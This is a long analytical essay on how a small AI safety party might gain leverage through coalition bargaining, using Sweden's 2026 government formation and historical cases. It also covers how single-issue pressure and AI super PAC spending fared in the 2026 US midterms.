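The index treats every order as equally likely and each bloc as a single player, which real blocs are not. A small party's leverage also depends on the voting rules. A nominee for Swedish prime minister fails only if at least 175 members vote no, according to the Riksdag's *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister* (2026), the parliament's notice of its latest vote on a prime minister. With 170 seats for the left, 165 for the right and 14 for the AI safety party, the left's leader would take office if the AI safety party abstained, but would lose by 179 votes to 170 if it joined the right in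 voting no. The party could therefore ask for something in return for abstaining.

### Choosing partners and writing the agreement

William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that parties build coalitions no larger than they need, because every extra partner wants a share of the rewards. Robert Axelrod added in 1970 that they prefer partners next to them on the left–right scale. An AI safety party is hard to place on that scale. Arpi asks how anyone can make politics out of an upheaval that follows neither national borders nor the left–right divide. The left and right blocs could each accept such a party without much ideological strain, but would have no natural reason to prefer it.

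Kaare Strøm found in *Minority Government and Majority Rule* (1990) that about a third of governments in postwar parliamentary democracies lacked a parliamentary majority. Some parties would rather influence a government from outside than share the blame for what it does.

The wording of the agreement matters a great deal to a party with one main demand. A promise that Sweden will "work for safe AI" is too vague to commit anyone to anything. If the agreement instead promises an AI safety institute by a set date and with a set budget, the party can check whether its partner has kept its word. A pause is harder to specify this way, because the Swedish government can promise to propose one but not that the United States and China will agree.

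### Dividing the ministries

Coalition partners usually share out ministries in proportion to the seats each brings. Political scientists call this Gamson's law, after the sociologist William Gamson, who proposed it in 1961. In a coalition of the left and the AI safety party, the small party supplies 14 of 184 seats:

14 ÷ 184 = 0.076, or about 7.6 per cent.

In a cabinet of 25, that comes to 1.9 ministers, so the small party could expect two. It could expect about the same in a coalition with the right. If ministries were divided according to the Shapley–Shubik index instead, it could expect eight. Researchers still disagree about why parties with so much bargaining power accept so few ministries, but proportional shares are at least easy to agree on quickly.

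The Swedish government that took office on 4 December 2026 provides a new test. Land's *Här är alla ministrar i nya regeringen 2026* (2026) lists its ministers. The table compares each party's number of ministers, including the prime minister, with its seats in Valmyndigheten's final count.

| Party | Seats | Share of the coalition's seats | Ministers | Share of ministers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates | 70 | 51.5% | 11 | 44% |
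| Centre Party | 25 | 18.4% | 5 | 20% |
| Christian Democrats | 22 | 16.2% | 5 | 20% |
| Liberals | 19 | 14.0% | 4 | 16% |

Strict proportionality would have given the Moderates about 13 ministerial posts, so they gave up two to their smaller partners. In 1973, Eric Browne and Mark Franklin found the same small bonus for small parties in data from many earlier coalitions.

Which ministry a party gets can matter more than how many it gets. A party that wants a global pause would want the foreign ministry most, and in Sweden in 2026 that went to Ebba Busch, whose Christian Democrats have only 22 seats. But a Swedish foreign minister could not campaign for a pause over colleagues' objections, because Swedish governments decide collectively. None of the ministerial titles on Land's list mentions AI or digital technology.

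### Holding partners to the deal

Ministers can stall a coalition partner's project until it fails and blame lawyers or a lack of money, so coalition parties monitor each other. Michael Thies (2001) showed that parties in several countries place junior ministers in departments that a partner controls. Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg (2011) found that parties also use parliamentary committees to rewrite bills from a partner's ministers. Both methods need enough people, and a party with 14 members in the Swedish parliament would struggle just to follow the work of its fifteen standing committees.

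A small party's last resort is to leave the government. In the German state of Hesse, the Greens entered a government for the first time in 1985, with Joschka Fischer as environment minister. In February 1987 they threatened to quit if the Social Democrats licensed a factory that made plutonium fuel. The state premier dismissed Fischer, and the coalition collapsed. The Greens had kept their promise to their voters, and they won 9.4 per cent of the vote at the next election, well above their previous result. But the conservatives and liberals, who favoured nuclear power, won the majority, which left the Greens with a worse government for their cause.

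The Swedish Left Party had more success in June 2021, when it helped bring down Stefan Löfven's Social Democratic government over a plan to let landlords set market rents in new buildings. Löfven returned to office within weeks, without the plan. An AI safety party would mostly need its partner to start something difficult and continue it for years, whereas the Left Party only needed the government to drop a plan.

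A party with 14 seats has won barely 4 per cent of the vote. If its departure caused an early election, it could fall below the electoral threshold and lose every seat. Its partners would know this, so they might not take a threat to leave very seriously.

### Sweden from September to December 2026

Sweden's left-leaning opposition won 176 seats in September, one more than it needed for a majority, yet Ulf Kristersson of the Moderates is still prime minister. *News Analysis* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, covers the 78 days it took to reach that result.

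Kristersson resigned four days after the election but stayed on as caretaker. The speaker of parliament first asked Magdalena Andersson, the Social Democratic leader, to form a government. She needed both the Left Party and the Centre Party, but the Left Party demanded cabinet seats in any government that depended on its votes, and the Centre Party refused to govern with the Left Party. On 15 October parliament rejected Andersson's proposal for a government of Social Democrats alone.

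The speaker then turned to the Centre Party's leader, Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, who tried to form a government with parties from both blocs, but only her own party voted for her on 3 November. With both alternatives gone, she reopened talks with Kristersson. Johannes Lindvall, a political scientist at Gothenburg, told ABC News (*Sweden's parliament hands Kristersson a new term*, 2026) that the Centre Party leans right on the economy but left on migration and the environment. The party agreed to join Kristersson only after the nationalist Sweden Democrats had dropped their own demand for ministers.

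Its council approved the move by 36 votes to 23. The next day, 30 November, parliament accepted Kristersson with 127 votes for and 158 against, while 61 Sweden Democrats abstained. Of the Centre Party's 25 MPs, seven voted no and two abstained. His four parties hold 136 seats, so they need help from other parties to pass anything the opposition resists.

These events complicate the power example, in which a bloc with 176 seats has an index of 1 and nobody else has any power. The 176 seats belonged to four parties that had never negotiated as a group, and one of them preferred the other side's offer to its own allies' demands. A small AI safety party could therefore matter even when one bloc seemed to have a majority, if the bloc needed it to stay together. Something unrelated to AI might still decide the talks, such as one party's refusal to sit in a cabinet with another.

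AI does not seem to have played any part in these talks. The coalition agreement, Moderaterna's *En samarbetsregering för tillväxt och välfärd* (2026), opens with a list of challenges that includes security, energy, climate change, an ageing population and low growth, but not AI. According to Dagens PS's *M, KD, L och C överens* (2026), the negotiating parties did include the use of forests, a favourite cause of the Centre Party, and subsidies for electric cars in the twelve-page agreement.

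### Does neutrality between left and right help?

In theory, a party bargains best if it can deal with both sides, because each side must offer it more than the other does. Suppose the left and right will never govern together, so their combined 335 seats no longer count as a possible majority, but the AI safety party will work with either. It then completes a workable majority in four of the six orders, which raises its power index from one third to two thirds. If it refuses to work with the right, the only possible majority is the left with the AI safety party, and each has an index of one half.

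Neutrality therefore helps a small party, though less than one might expect. The figure of one half for a party tied to the left is also too high in practice, because the left could offer the party little, knowing it would never put the right in power.

Germany's Free Democrats are the best historical case for a small party being willing to govern with either main party. They rarely won much more than a tenth of the vote, but governed with the Christian Democrats or the Social Democrats for about forty years between 1949 and 1998. In 2017 New Zealand First, with 9 of 120 seats, negotiated with both main parties and chose Labour. It received four of twenty cabinet posts, including deputy prime minister and foreign minister.

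Both parties lost votes after changing or choosing sides. The Free Democrats switched partners in 1982 and fell from 10.6 to 7 per cent at the next election. New Zealand First fell from 7.2 to 2.6 per cent in 2020 and lost every seat, partly because many of its voters had wanted it to choose the other side. An AI safety party with supporters on both left and right would disappoint many of them whichever side it chose.

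Sweden's Centre Party did well in government posts, with five ministries and the deputy prime minister. But in Xinhua's *Swedish parliament re-elects Kristersson as PM* (2026), Thand Ringqvist calls the coalition her party's "third choice". The party had run on Andersson's side, and Green leaders called its switch a betrayal. A party that announced before the election that it would deal with anyone might avoid that charge, but potential partners would still wonder whether it would leave them mid-term for a better offer.

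Budgets make it difficult to stay neutral. In November 2021 the Centre Party let Andersson become prime minister but refused to support her budget. Parliament adopted the opposition's budget the same day, the Greens walked out of the government, and she resigned after seven hours, though parliament elected her again the next week. Since then no Swedish party leader can treat the votes on a prime minister and a budget as separate. Anyone who gives the AI safety party what it wants will ask it to vote every autumn for a budget that covers taxes, hospitals and defence. After the first such vote, many people would see it as a party of the left or the right.

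Neutrality works better for a single agreement than for a whole term. Before a government forms, a neutral party can ask both sides for the same AI law and accept whichever offer is more specific. If both agree, it has won most of what it wanted and can choose between them on other grounds. It loses much of its bargaining power once it chooses, so it should try to get the difficult promises carried out in the first year.

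### Cabinet seats or a support agreement

A party can also stay outside the cabinet and sign a support agreement, promising its votes on budgets and other key questions in return for policy concessions. The Danish People's Party did this for centre-right governments from 2001 to 2011. It obtained some of Europe's strictest immigration laws and won about 12 per cent of the vote in both 2001 and 2011. The Sweden Democrats signed a similar agreement of more than sixty pages with Kristersson in 2022, but their vote fell from 20.5 per cent that year to 17.5 per cent in 2026.

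New Zealand's Labour-led government had both kinds of partner. New Zealand First sat in cabinet, while the Greens supported the government and held three ministerial posts outside cabinet. The Greens got a climate law with binding targets and an independent commission, and the main opposition party also voted for the law. In the 2020 election the Greens' vote share rose from 6.3 to 7.9 per cent, while New Zealand First's collapsed. Green voters also liked a Labour government much more than New Zealand First voters did, so the form of the deal explains only part of the difference.

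A party can influence a government without an agreement. Kristersson's new government has none with the Sweden Democrats, who hold 62 seats. Within days, on 3 December, they announced that they would not vote for the budget that his three old coalition parties had proposed. According to B.T.'s *Sverigedemokraterna vil ikke stemme for borgerligt budgetforslag* (2026), they planned to vote for their own budget and, once that had failed, for the caretaker budget, which contained no election promises. If they had abstained, the three left-leaning opposition parties could have passed their budget by 151 votes to 136. Lindgren (2026), in *Politikreporter*, quotes the Swedish Television reporter Julia Lindvall, who took the announcement as a signal that nobody can count on the party's support without negotiating first.

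Demokraatti's *Ruotsi sai uuden porvarihallituksen* (2026) relays a report from the next day that the Sweden Democrats and the three parties had agreed to add about €3 billion to the caretaker budget, including help with household electricity bills. On 5 December, ahead of the vote on 9 December, the finance minister said that all four governing parties had agreed on a budget, according to Ålandstidningen's *Svantesson* (2026).

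A much smaller party could not have done this. If an AI safety party had held 14 of the Sweden Democrats' seats, the government could have added them to its 136 and reached 150. That is one short of the left's 151, so the government would still have had to turn to the Sweden Democrats.

Whether an AI safety party does better by joining a government or supporting it from outside depends on what the party wants. An AI safety institute needs a law or a line in the budget, and a support agreement can secure either without making the party defend everything else the government does. But only ministers negotiate with other governments, vote in the Council of the EU and see most classified intelligence, so a party that wants an international pause gives up a lot by staying outside the cabinet.

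### The German Greens and the nuclear exit

The German Greens entered national government in October 1998 with 6.7 per cent of the vote and 47 seats. Their only realistic partner was the Social Democrats, whose leader, Gerhard Schröder, could have governed with the Christian Democrats instead. Even so, the Greens received three ministries, including foreign affairs and the environment, a somewhat larger share than Gamson's law predicts.

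The German Greens had campaigned for a rapid end to nuclear power. After long talks with the electricity companies, their coalition passed a law in 2002 that banned new plants and gave each existing one a lifetime of about 32 years. Only two reactors closed before the coalition lost power in 2005. Many anti-nuclear activists saw the law as permission for the plants to run for two more decades.

An issue far from the party's main cause did it the most damage. In spring 1999 the government sent German aircraft to join NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The Greens had roots in the peace movement, and at a party congress that May someone threw a bag of red paint at Fischer, by then foreign minister, and burst his eardrum. A month later the party won 6.4 per cent in the European election, down from 10.1 per cent five years earlier. It recovered by the next national election, in 2002, when its share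 rose to 8.6 per cent. Fischer had become one of the most popular politicians in the country, and the party could point to the nuclear law as an achievement of its four years in government.

Angela Merkel's next coalition amended the law in 2010 to extend the reactors' lives, then reversed itself after the Fukushima accident a few months later. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, forty-three years after the Greens formed their party. The Greens had won the compromise while in government, but the reactors would have run for longer without the accident.

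### The Czech Pirates in government

The Czech Pirate Party won 10.8 per cent of the vote and 22 of 200 seats in 2017. For the 2021 election it formed a joint list with the Mayors and Independents, a more centrist party. The list won 37 seats, but only four went to Pirates, because voters could mark the candidates they preferred and the Mayors' supporters did this far more effectively.

The Czech Pirates joined Petr Fiala's five-party government and received three of its eighteen posts. In proportion to their seats (Gamson's law), they would have received less than one. Their leader, Ivan Bartoš, became deputy prime minister for digitalisation, the subject on which voters trusted them most. But the government had 108 seats and needed only 101, so it could continue without the Pirates, which left them almost no bargaining power. The Christian Democrats in the coalition blocked a legal, regulated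 market for cannabis, one of the Pirates' best-known demands.

In July 2024 Bartoš's ministry launched an online system for building permits, which worked so badly that many local offices could hardly process applications. The Pirates lost nearly all of their 99 seats on regional councils that September. Fiala dismissed Bartoš days later and the party left the government. Jan Lipavský, the Pirates' foreign minister, left the party instead and kept his job. The government still had 104 seats without the Pirates.

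The Pirates returned to opposition and won about 9 per cent and 18 seats in October 2025, with some Greens on their list. They had lost their regional councillors, their leader and their foreign minister as a result of governing, but the party survived. An AI safety party can expect to receive the ministry or agency closest to its cause, as the Pirates did, and to take the blame if something goes wrong there. After a serious AI accident, voters might well ask why the party that had warned about it failed to prevent it while in charge.

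### What governing costs a new party

Governments usually lose votes at the next election. Peter Nannestad and Martin Paldam estimated in 2002 that the average government in an established democracy loses about 2.5 percentage points. Heike Klüver and Jae-Jae Spoon (2020), using elections across Europe since the 1970s, found that junior partners in particular lose votes, because they have to compromise and voters struggle to see what they achieved. Joost van Spanje found in 2011 that parties that had campaigned against the political establishment lost more than others after governing. An AI safety party that accuses every established party of ignoring a mortal danger would run some risk of similar losses.

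Even an average loss could leave a party near the threshold with no seats. If a coalition of 184 seats lost 2.5 points and each partner bore its proportional share, an AI safety party with 14 of those seats would lose only 14/184 × 2.5, or 0.19 points. But in Sweden, where the threshold is 4 per cent, a party that had won 4.1 per cent would fall to 3.9 and lose all its seats. The Swedish Greens first joined a government in 2014 with 6.9 per cent of the vote and fell to 4.4 per cent four years later, close to the threshold. Ireland's Greens joined a government in 2007 with six seats and lost all of them in 2011, after a banking crisis unrelated to the environment.

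A party that expects a catastrophe within a few years might accept losing all its seats at the next election in exchange for a pause in AI development. If the pause is worth more than the party's survival, it should take that deal. But the choice is rarely that clear, because the partner also has to keep its promises after the election, and a party without seats cannot hold the partner to them.

### What one government could do about a global risk

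On the day the new government took office, PauseAI Sweden's Hådén published the appeal for a unity government against the threats from AI. Sweden had a unity government from December 1939, after the Soviet Union attacked Finland, until the end of the war. It included all the parties in parliament except the Communists. Nobody in the established parties treats AI as such an emergency, and Thand Ringqvist's attempt in November suggests how hard it is to combine even a few parties from the two blocs in peacetime.

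A unity government would also leave an AI safety party without bargaining power, because left and right together would have 335 seats and would not need the party's 14. The party could still welcome it, since a policy supported by both blocs would survive a change of government. Cross-party talks are a more modest option within reach. In Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026), Kristersson promises regular talks with the leaders of all parties in parliament, and the coalition also plans broad talks on energy. A party with seats could ask for similar talks on AI.

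If the party obtained everything a Swedish government could give, Sweden would have a well-funded institute, stricter rules for AI in public services, and a foreign minister who raised the idea of a pause at every meeting. None of the leading AI companies would have to stop training larger models. When Swedish Radio asked Erik Slottner, then minister for digitalisation, about researchers who think AI could threaten humanity's existence within the coming parliamentary term, he said he did not share their view, but that if they were right, "the race is already run". Heath notes that he also pointed to the AI guidelines that countries have agreed through Unesco, the UN's cultural organisation, though it remains to be seen whether dictatorships will follow them.

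Small countries have sometimes started international efforts that large ones joined. In 1968 Sweden proposed a UN conference on the environment, which met in Stockholm in 1972 and led to the UN's environment programme. But the countries that matter most may stay out. Canada hosted the signing of the treaty against landmines in 1997, and well over a hundred countries have joined it, though the United States, Russia and China have not. A treaty against superintelligence would achieve very little without the United States and China.

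A Swedish minister can do more through the EU, because its rules apply to American companies that want to sell AI in Europe. Sweden has one of 27 votes and just over 2 per cent of the EU's population. Most EU laws need the support of 15 countries that together have 65 per cent of the population. Slottner was right that one minister cannot influence China, but a minister who persuaded the German and French governments could affect what American developers have to test before they release a model in Europe.

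### The years it takes

Parties that grew out of a movement or a single cause have usually taken a long time to enter government. The table lists several of them and one well-known exception.

| Party | Founded | First seats in national parliament | First national government | Years from founding to office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pim Fortuyn List (Netherlands) | 2002 | 2002 | 2002 | Less than 1 |
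| Czech Pirates | 2009 | 2017 | 2021 | 12 |
| German Greens | 1980 | 1983 | 1998 | 18 |
| Irish Greens | 1981 | 1989 | 2007 | 26 |
| Swedish Greens | 1981 | 1988 | 2014 | 33 |
| Party for the Animals (Netherlands) | 2002 | 2006 | None yet | More than 20 |

The table lists only successes, apart from the Party for the Animals. Most new parties never enter a national parliament, so the typical wait for an AI safety party would probably be longer than the table suggests.

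A party founded in 2026 would take office in 2038 if it progressed as fast as the Czech Pirates, or in 2059 if it progressed as fast as the Swedish Greens. The founders of RegleraAI.nu, who warned that the 2026 election might be Sweden's last, do not think they have that long. The next regular election is in September 2030.

How much this matters depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is in any given year. If the chance is 10 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that it has not arrived after n years is 0.9 to the power of n, which is 66 per cent after four years, in time for one more election, 28 per cent after twelve and 15 per cent after eighteen. At 20 per cent a year, the figures are 41, 7 and 2 per cent. There could still be some point in building a party slowly if the chance is 10 per cent a year, but at 20 per cent the party would almost always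 come to power too late.

The Pim Fortuyn List shows that a new party can enter government much sooner. Fortuyn, a well-known columnist, founded it in February 2002, and an environmental activist murdered him nine days before the election in May. The party won 17 per cent of the vote and entered government in July. Its inexperienced ministers quarrelled so badly that the government fell after 87 days, and at the next election the party's vote dropped by two thirds. An AI disaster might bring a new party into office just as fast, but its ministers would have to negotiate with the American and Chinese governments within months of becoming politicians.

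## Influencing existing parties instead of founding one

Campaigners who don't think they have twelve or thirty years can pressure parties that already hold power. To do this, they need politicians to believe that a position on AI will win or lose them votes, but the number of votes can be small. In Sweden in 2026, about 50,000 votes separated the two blocs. Each voter who switches blocs narrows the gap by two votes, so about 25,000 people willing to switch over AI could have closed it. A new party would have needed about 273,000 votes to win its first seats.

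All 25,000 voters would have had to move in the same direction, and party leaders would have had to know about them in advance. Most of the work of influencing existing parties is finding such voters or convincing politicians they exist.

### Why politicians give in to a minority

In *The Tyranny of the Single-Minded* (2021), the economists Laurent Bouton, Paola Conconi, Francisco Pino and Maurizio Zanardi explain why politicians often side with a small group against most voters. In their model, politicians want to be re-elected but also have their own views. Most voters choose between candidates on major issues such as the economy, while a minority votes only on one secondary issue.

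Some made-up numbers show how the minority can win. Suppose that 60 per cent of a state's voters want stricter gun laws, but only one in fifty of them would switch candidates over it. The other 40 per cent oppose such laws, and one in ten of them would switch. A senator who votes for the laws could gain

0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012, or 1.2 per cent of voters,

and lose

0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04, or 4 per cent.

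A senator who privately agrees with the majority then has to choose between voting that way and protecting their chance of re-election. In the model, the senator votes with the majority early in the term, because voters will have forgotten by the next election, and switches to the minority's side as the election approaches. This shift happens only if the minority is medium-sized, since a senator can ignore a tiny group and has to please a very large one throughout the term.

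The US Senate is a good place to test this because senators serve six years and a third of the seats come up every two years, so senators close to an election vote on the same bills as senators who are years away from one. Bouton and colleagues found that as their own elections approached, Democrats became more likely to vote against gun control and Republicans more likely to vote for environmental protection. Senators who were about to retire did not shift, which suggests that the others shifted for fear of losing. The researchers found no shift on abortion. Both sides of that issue have voters who care about little else, so a senator who pleases one group angers the other.

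As a voting issue, AI in 2026 looked more like the environment than like abortion. Only 1 to 3 per cent of Americans named it when they had to choose their most important issue, but probably even fewer would reject a candidate for regulating it too strictly. Still, that group may be too small for most senators to notice, and its members want different things. The industry also doesn't need supporters who vote on AI alone, because it can buy advertising that wins over people who don't care about AI.

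### The Prohibition Party and the Anti-Saloon League

American opponents of alcohol ran their own party while also trying to influence existing ones. The Prohibition Party, founded in 1869, has run a candidate for president in every election since 1872. Its best result was in 1892, when John Bidwell won 2.2 per cent of the vote.

The Prohibition Party's most consequential result came in 1884, but it didn't help the party's cause. Its presidential candidate, John St. John, a former Republican governor of Kansas, won about 25,000 votes in New York. The Republican candidate, James Blaine, lost the state by little more than 1,000 votes and would have become president if he had won it. The Democrat who won, Grover Cleveland, had no interest in banning alcohol, and angry Republicans burned effigies of St. John.

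The Prohibition Party also argued over how many issues to take on, a question that later divided Germany's Pirates. At its 1896 convention, the "broad-gaugers" wanted the party to take positions on the currency and votes for women, while the "narrow-gaugers" wanted it to address only alcohol. The narrow-gaugers won, their opponents left to found another party, and the Prohibition Party's share of the vote fell to 0.9 per cent that year.

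The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Ohio in 1893, ran no candidates of its own. It asked Republicans and Democrats whether they would vote for laws against saloons, but not whether they drank. It backed those who said yes and campaigned against those who said no. Protestant churches gave it audiences, small regular donations and a way to tell its supporters how to vote.

The League's most famous early victory was the defeat of Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick. Herrick had won by more than 100,000 votes in 1903 but then weakened a bill that let neighbourhoods ban saloons. In 1905 the League campaigned for his Democratic opponent, John Pattison, who won by more than 40,000. The League was not solely responsible, because voters were also angry about the power of a Republican party boss in Cincinnati. But the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor won on the same day, so many people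 had evidently voted against Herrick and not against his party, as politicians in Ohio could see.

In December 1914 a majority of the US House voted for a constitutional amendment banning alcohol, but not the two thirds it needed. The Anti-Saloon League then concentrated on the next congressional elections. Congress passed the amendment in 1917 with votes from both parties, and the states ratified it by January 1919. The new federal income tax also helped by making the government less dependent on taxing alcohol. The war helped too, because it turned many Americans against the brewers, who were often of German descent.

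Ratification came 26 years after the League's founding, which is no faster than the Greens' path into government. The Prohibition Party had by then been campaigning for fifty years, and had kept the demand alive when neither large party would support it. But the League found the method that worked in a winner-take-all system. It could do so because thousands of congregations met every Sunday, and AI safety campaigners don't yet have a comparable network.

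### Who paid for the AI super PACs

Unlike the League, which drew on congregations, the groups that tried to influence the 2026 midterms drew on large donors. By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million. Gage attributes $27.9 million of this to the industry's side and $44.4 million to groups that want stricter rules. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a higher count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

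Leading the Future is the industry's main network. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants one light set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The network had spent more than $24 million on primaries by the end of June, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), and Stan puts its general election spending at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Together, these two figures exceed Gage's total for the whole industry side, so all these amounts are rough.

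The main network on the safety side is Public First. Its parent, the nonprofit Public First Action, is led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It said in June that it had raised $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) lists three super PACs tied to it: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for candidates of either party. Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. The network had spent about $20 million by the end of June. In July it announced another $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress (Jenkins, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026).

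Two smaller groups, both closer to the AI populists, set out to defeat candidates. Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June with money from AI company employees and teachers' unions. Curi (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the group spent $285,000 supporting one candidate in New York and then announced $1.2 million for its first general election advertising. Tomorrow Together, led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, targeted six Republicans. According to Gage, the backers of these groups include Democratic Party donors.

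Most of the money went into primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used federal records to show that the two large networks spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. A week before election day, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

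Bores, a New York State Assembly member who once worked for the data company Palantir, entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in October 2025. Jerry Nadler was retiring from the seat, which covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary usually decides the election.

Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Governor Kathy Hochul had its reporting duties and penalties weakened before it took effect. Leading the Future supported the weaker version, but CNBC reports that it spent about $8 million against Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger one. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* quotes an early advertisement warning that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Three AI-focused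 super PACs responded by spending nearly $19 million to support Bores, $13 million of it from Public First's Democratic arm.

On 23 June Bores lost to another member of the State Assembly, Micah Lasher. With 94 per cent of ballot scanners reporting, PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026) gave these shares:

| Candidate | Share of the vote |
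|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 39.0% |
| Alex Bores | 35.0% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 10.8% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7.1% |
| George Conway | 6.1% |

The industry's attacks may not have caused his defeat. His supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, and the attacks also made him famous. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that the super PAC had not celebrated the defeat and probably knew it was not responsible.

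Lasher also had strong support. Nadler, who had represented Manhattan since 1992, endorsed him on 9 February (Ballotpedia, *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*). Former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million. Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) describes Lasher as the expected winner throughout.

Voters may have cared more about other things. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen faster than any other issue but ranked 29th of 39. Those who did care about AI had little reason to insist on Bores, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. Some may also have disliked seeing AI money on both sides. On election night, Lasher told the two companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

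Bores lost to Lasher by four percentage points, so he would have won if just over two in every hundred voters had switched from Lasher to him. Almost any of these explanations could account for a gap that small, so it is impossible to pick one.

The result was better for AI safety than it looked, because the winner wanted much the same laws as Bores. For the same reason, it was a poor return on $19 million. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were trying to send a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who regulates AI without the industry's input will face an expensive campaign. Public First wanted to show that a champion of regulation can count on its support and win. A cautious legislator could focus on the fact that Bores became a national figure, or on the fact that he gave up a safe seat in the State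 Assembly and lost.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, sent a clearer signal for far less money. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI money in politics and won his state senate race on the same day Bores lost.

### The results in November

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the general election, and a candidate's party was a much better predictor of whether they won than which AI donors backed them. The table shows the results Gage reports for each network's candidates, except Leading the Future's wins in safe seats. Curi, writing a month before the election, listed Feely and Gomez among Leading the Future's candidates.

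| Network | Republicans it backed | Democrats it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout and Jay Feely lost | Jared Moskowitz won; Jimmy Gomez lost to another Democrat |
| Public First | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost; Pete Ricketts won | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won |

Eight of the nine Republicans lost, regardless of which side of the AI debate had paid for their advertising. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks backed opposing candidates at some point in the campaign. Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by the industry network, beat Singer, the Republican backed by the safety network. If voters had been choosing on AI safety, Singer should have won.

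Public First had spent money on Republican candidates because it wants AI safety to have supporters in both parties. According to White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, it spent $960,000 in Alabama to help Marques win a primary in a district redrawn to favour Republicans, but the Democrat Shomari Figures kept the seat. The Democrats it backed include Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law and will now sit in Congress. But its Republican candidates lost, so it has fewer allies in a party that can still block most bills in the Senate.

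Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together appeared to have the best record, since all 11 of their targets lost. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. Four of the nine, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan, were House members who had each won by less than four points in 2024. Members like these tend to lose in a bad year for their party, whether or not a super PAC opposes them.

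Even if each of the nine Republicans had had an independent 90 per cent chance of losing, there would have been about a 39 per cent chance that all nine lost (0.9 to the power of 9). Their results also all depended on the national mood, which makes nine losses even less surprising.

The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, is more informative because a swing from Republicans to Democrats cannot explain his defeat. Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat backed by Leading the Future, lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. But he had won only 51 per cent against another Democrat in 2022, before anyone campaigned on AI, so he was already vulnerable.

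South Carolina offers the best evidence that campaigning on AI can win votes. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million there on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, by Stan's figures. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that had last elected a Democratic senator in 1998. However, Democrats also won Senate seats that year in Texas and Kansas, where they had gone even longer without winning one.

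### What the money can and cannot explain

A super PAC's high success rate is a poor guide to its influence because super PACs choose which races to spend on. CNBC found in July that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and that Public First's candidates had won every race except Bores's. Many of these candidates were never in danger of losing. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $747,550 and $511,025 on two Texans who both won without a run-off.

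Backing likely winners can greatly inflate a super PAC's success rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its spokesman could still report a success rate of about 92 per cent. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed candidates who were likely to lose, which can have a similar effect.

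Candidates also advertised on these subjects themselves. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats' paid ads attacked the technology industry or discussed AI, and cites estimates of about $60 million in spending. That is nearly as much as all the AI super PACs spent together. The campaign group argues that Democrats would not have paid for such messages without testing them on voters. The ads are good evidence of what campaigns expected to work, but they make the super PACs' effect even harder to isolate.

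Jenkins reports that researchers had collected more than 175 of the super PACs' advertisements by August, and that most did not discuss AI as an issue. Someone who saw an advertisement about healthcare costs and voted for the candidate it praised expressed no view about AI, even though an AI company may have funded the advertisement. The results of such campaigns therefore cannot show whether voters want AI safety.

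A super PAC can influence the winner even if its ads are about other issues, because the winner knows who paid for them. In Bouton and colleagues' model, politicians fear voters who care about only one issue. With a super PAC, they fear single-issue donors instead, and the ads use other issues to reach everyone else. Crypto companies used this method in 2024, when heavy spending by their super PAC, Fairshake, frightened many members of Congress. The next year, Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency. But the method needs money every two years, and politicians have to believe that it works. In October, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

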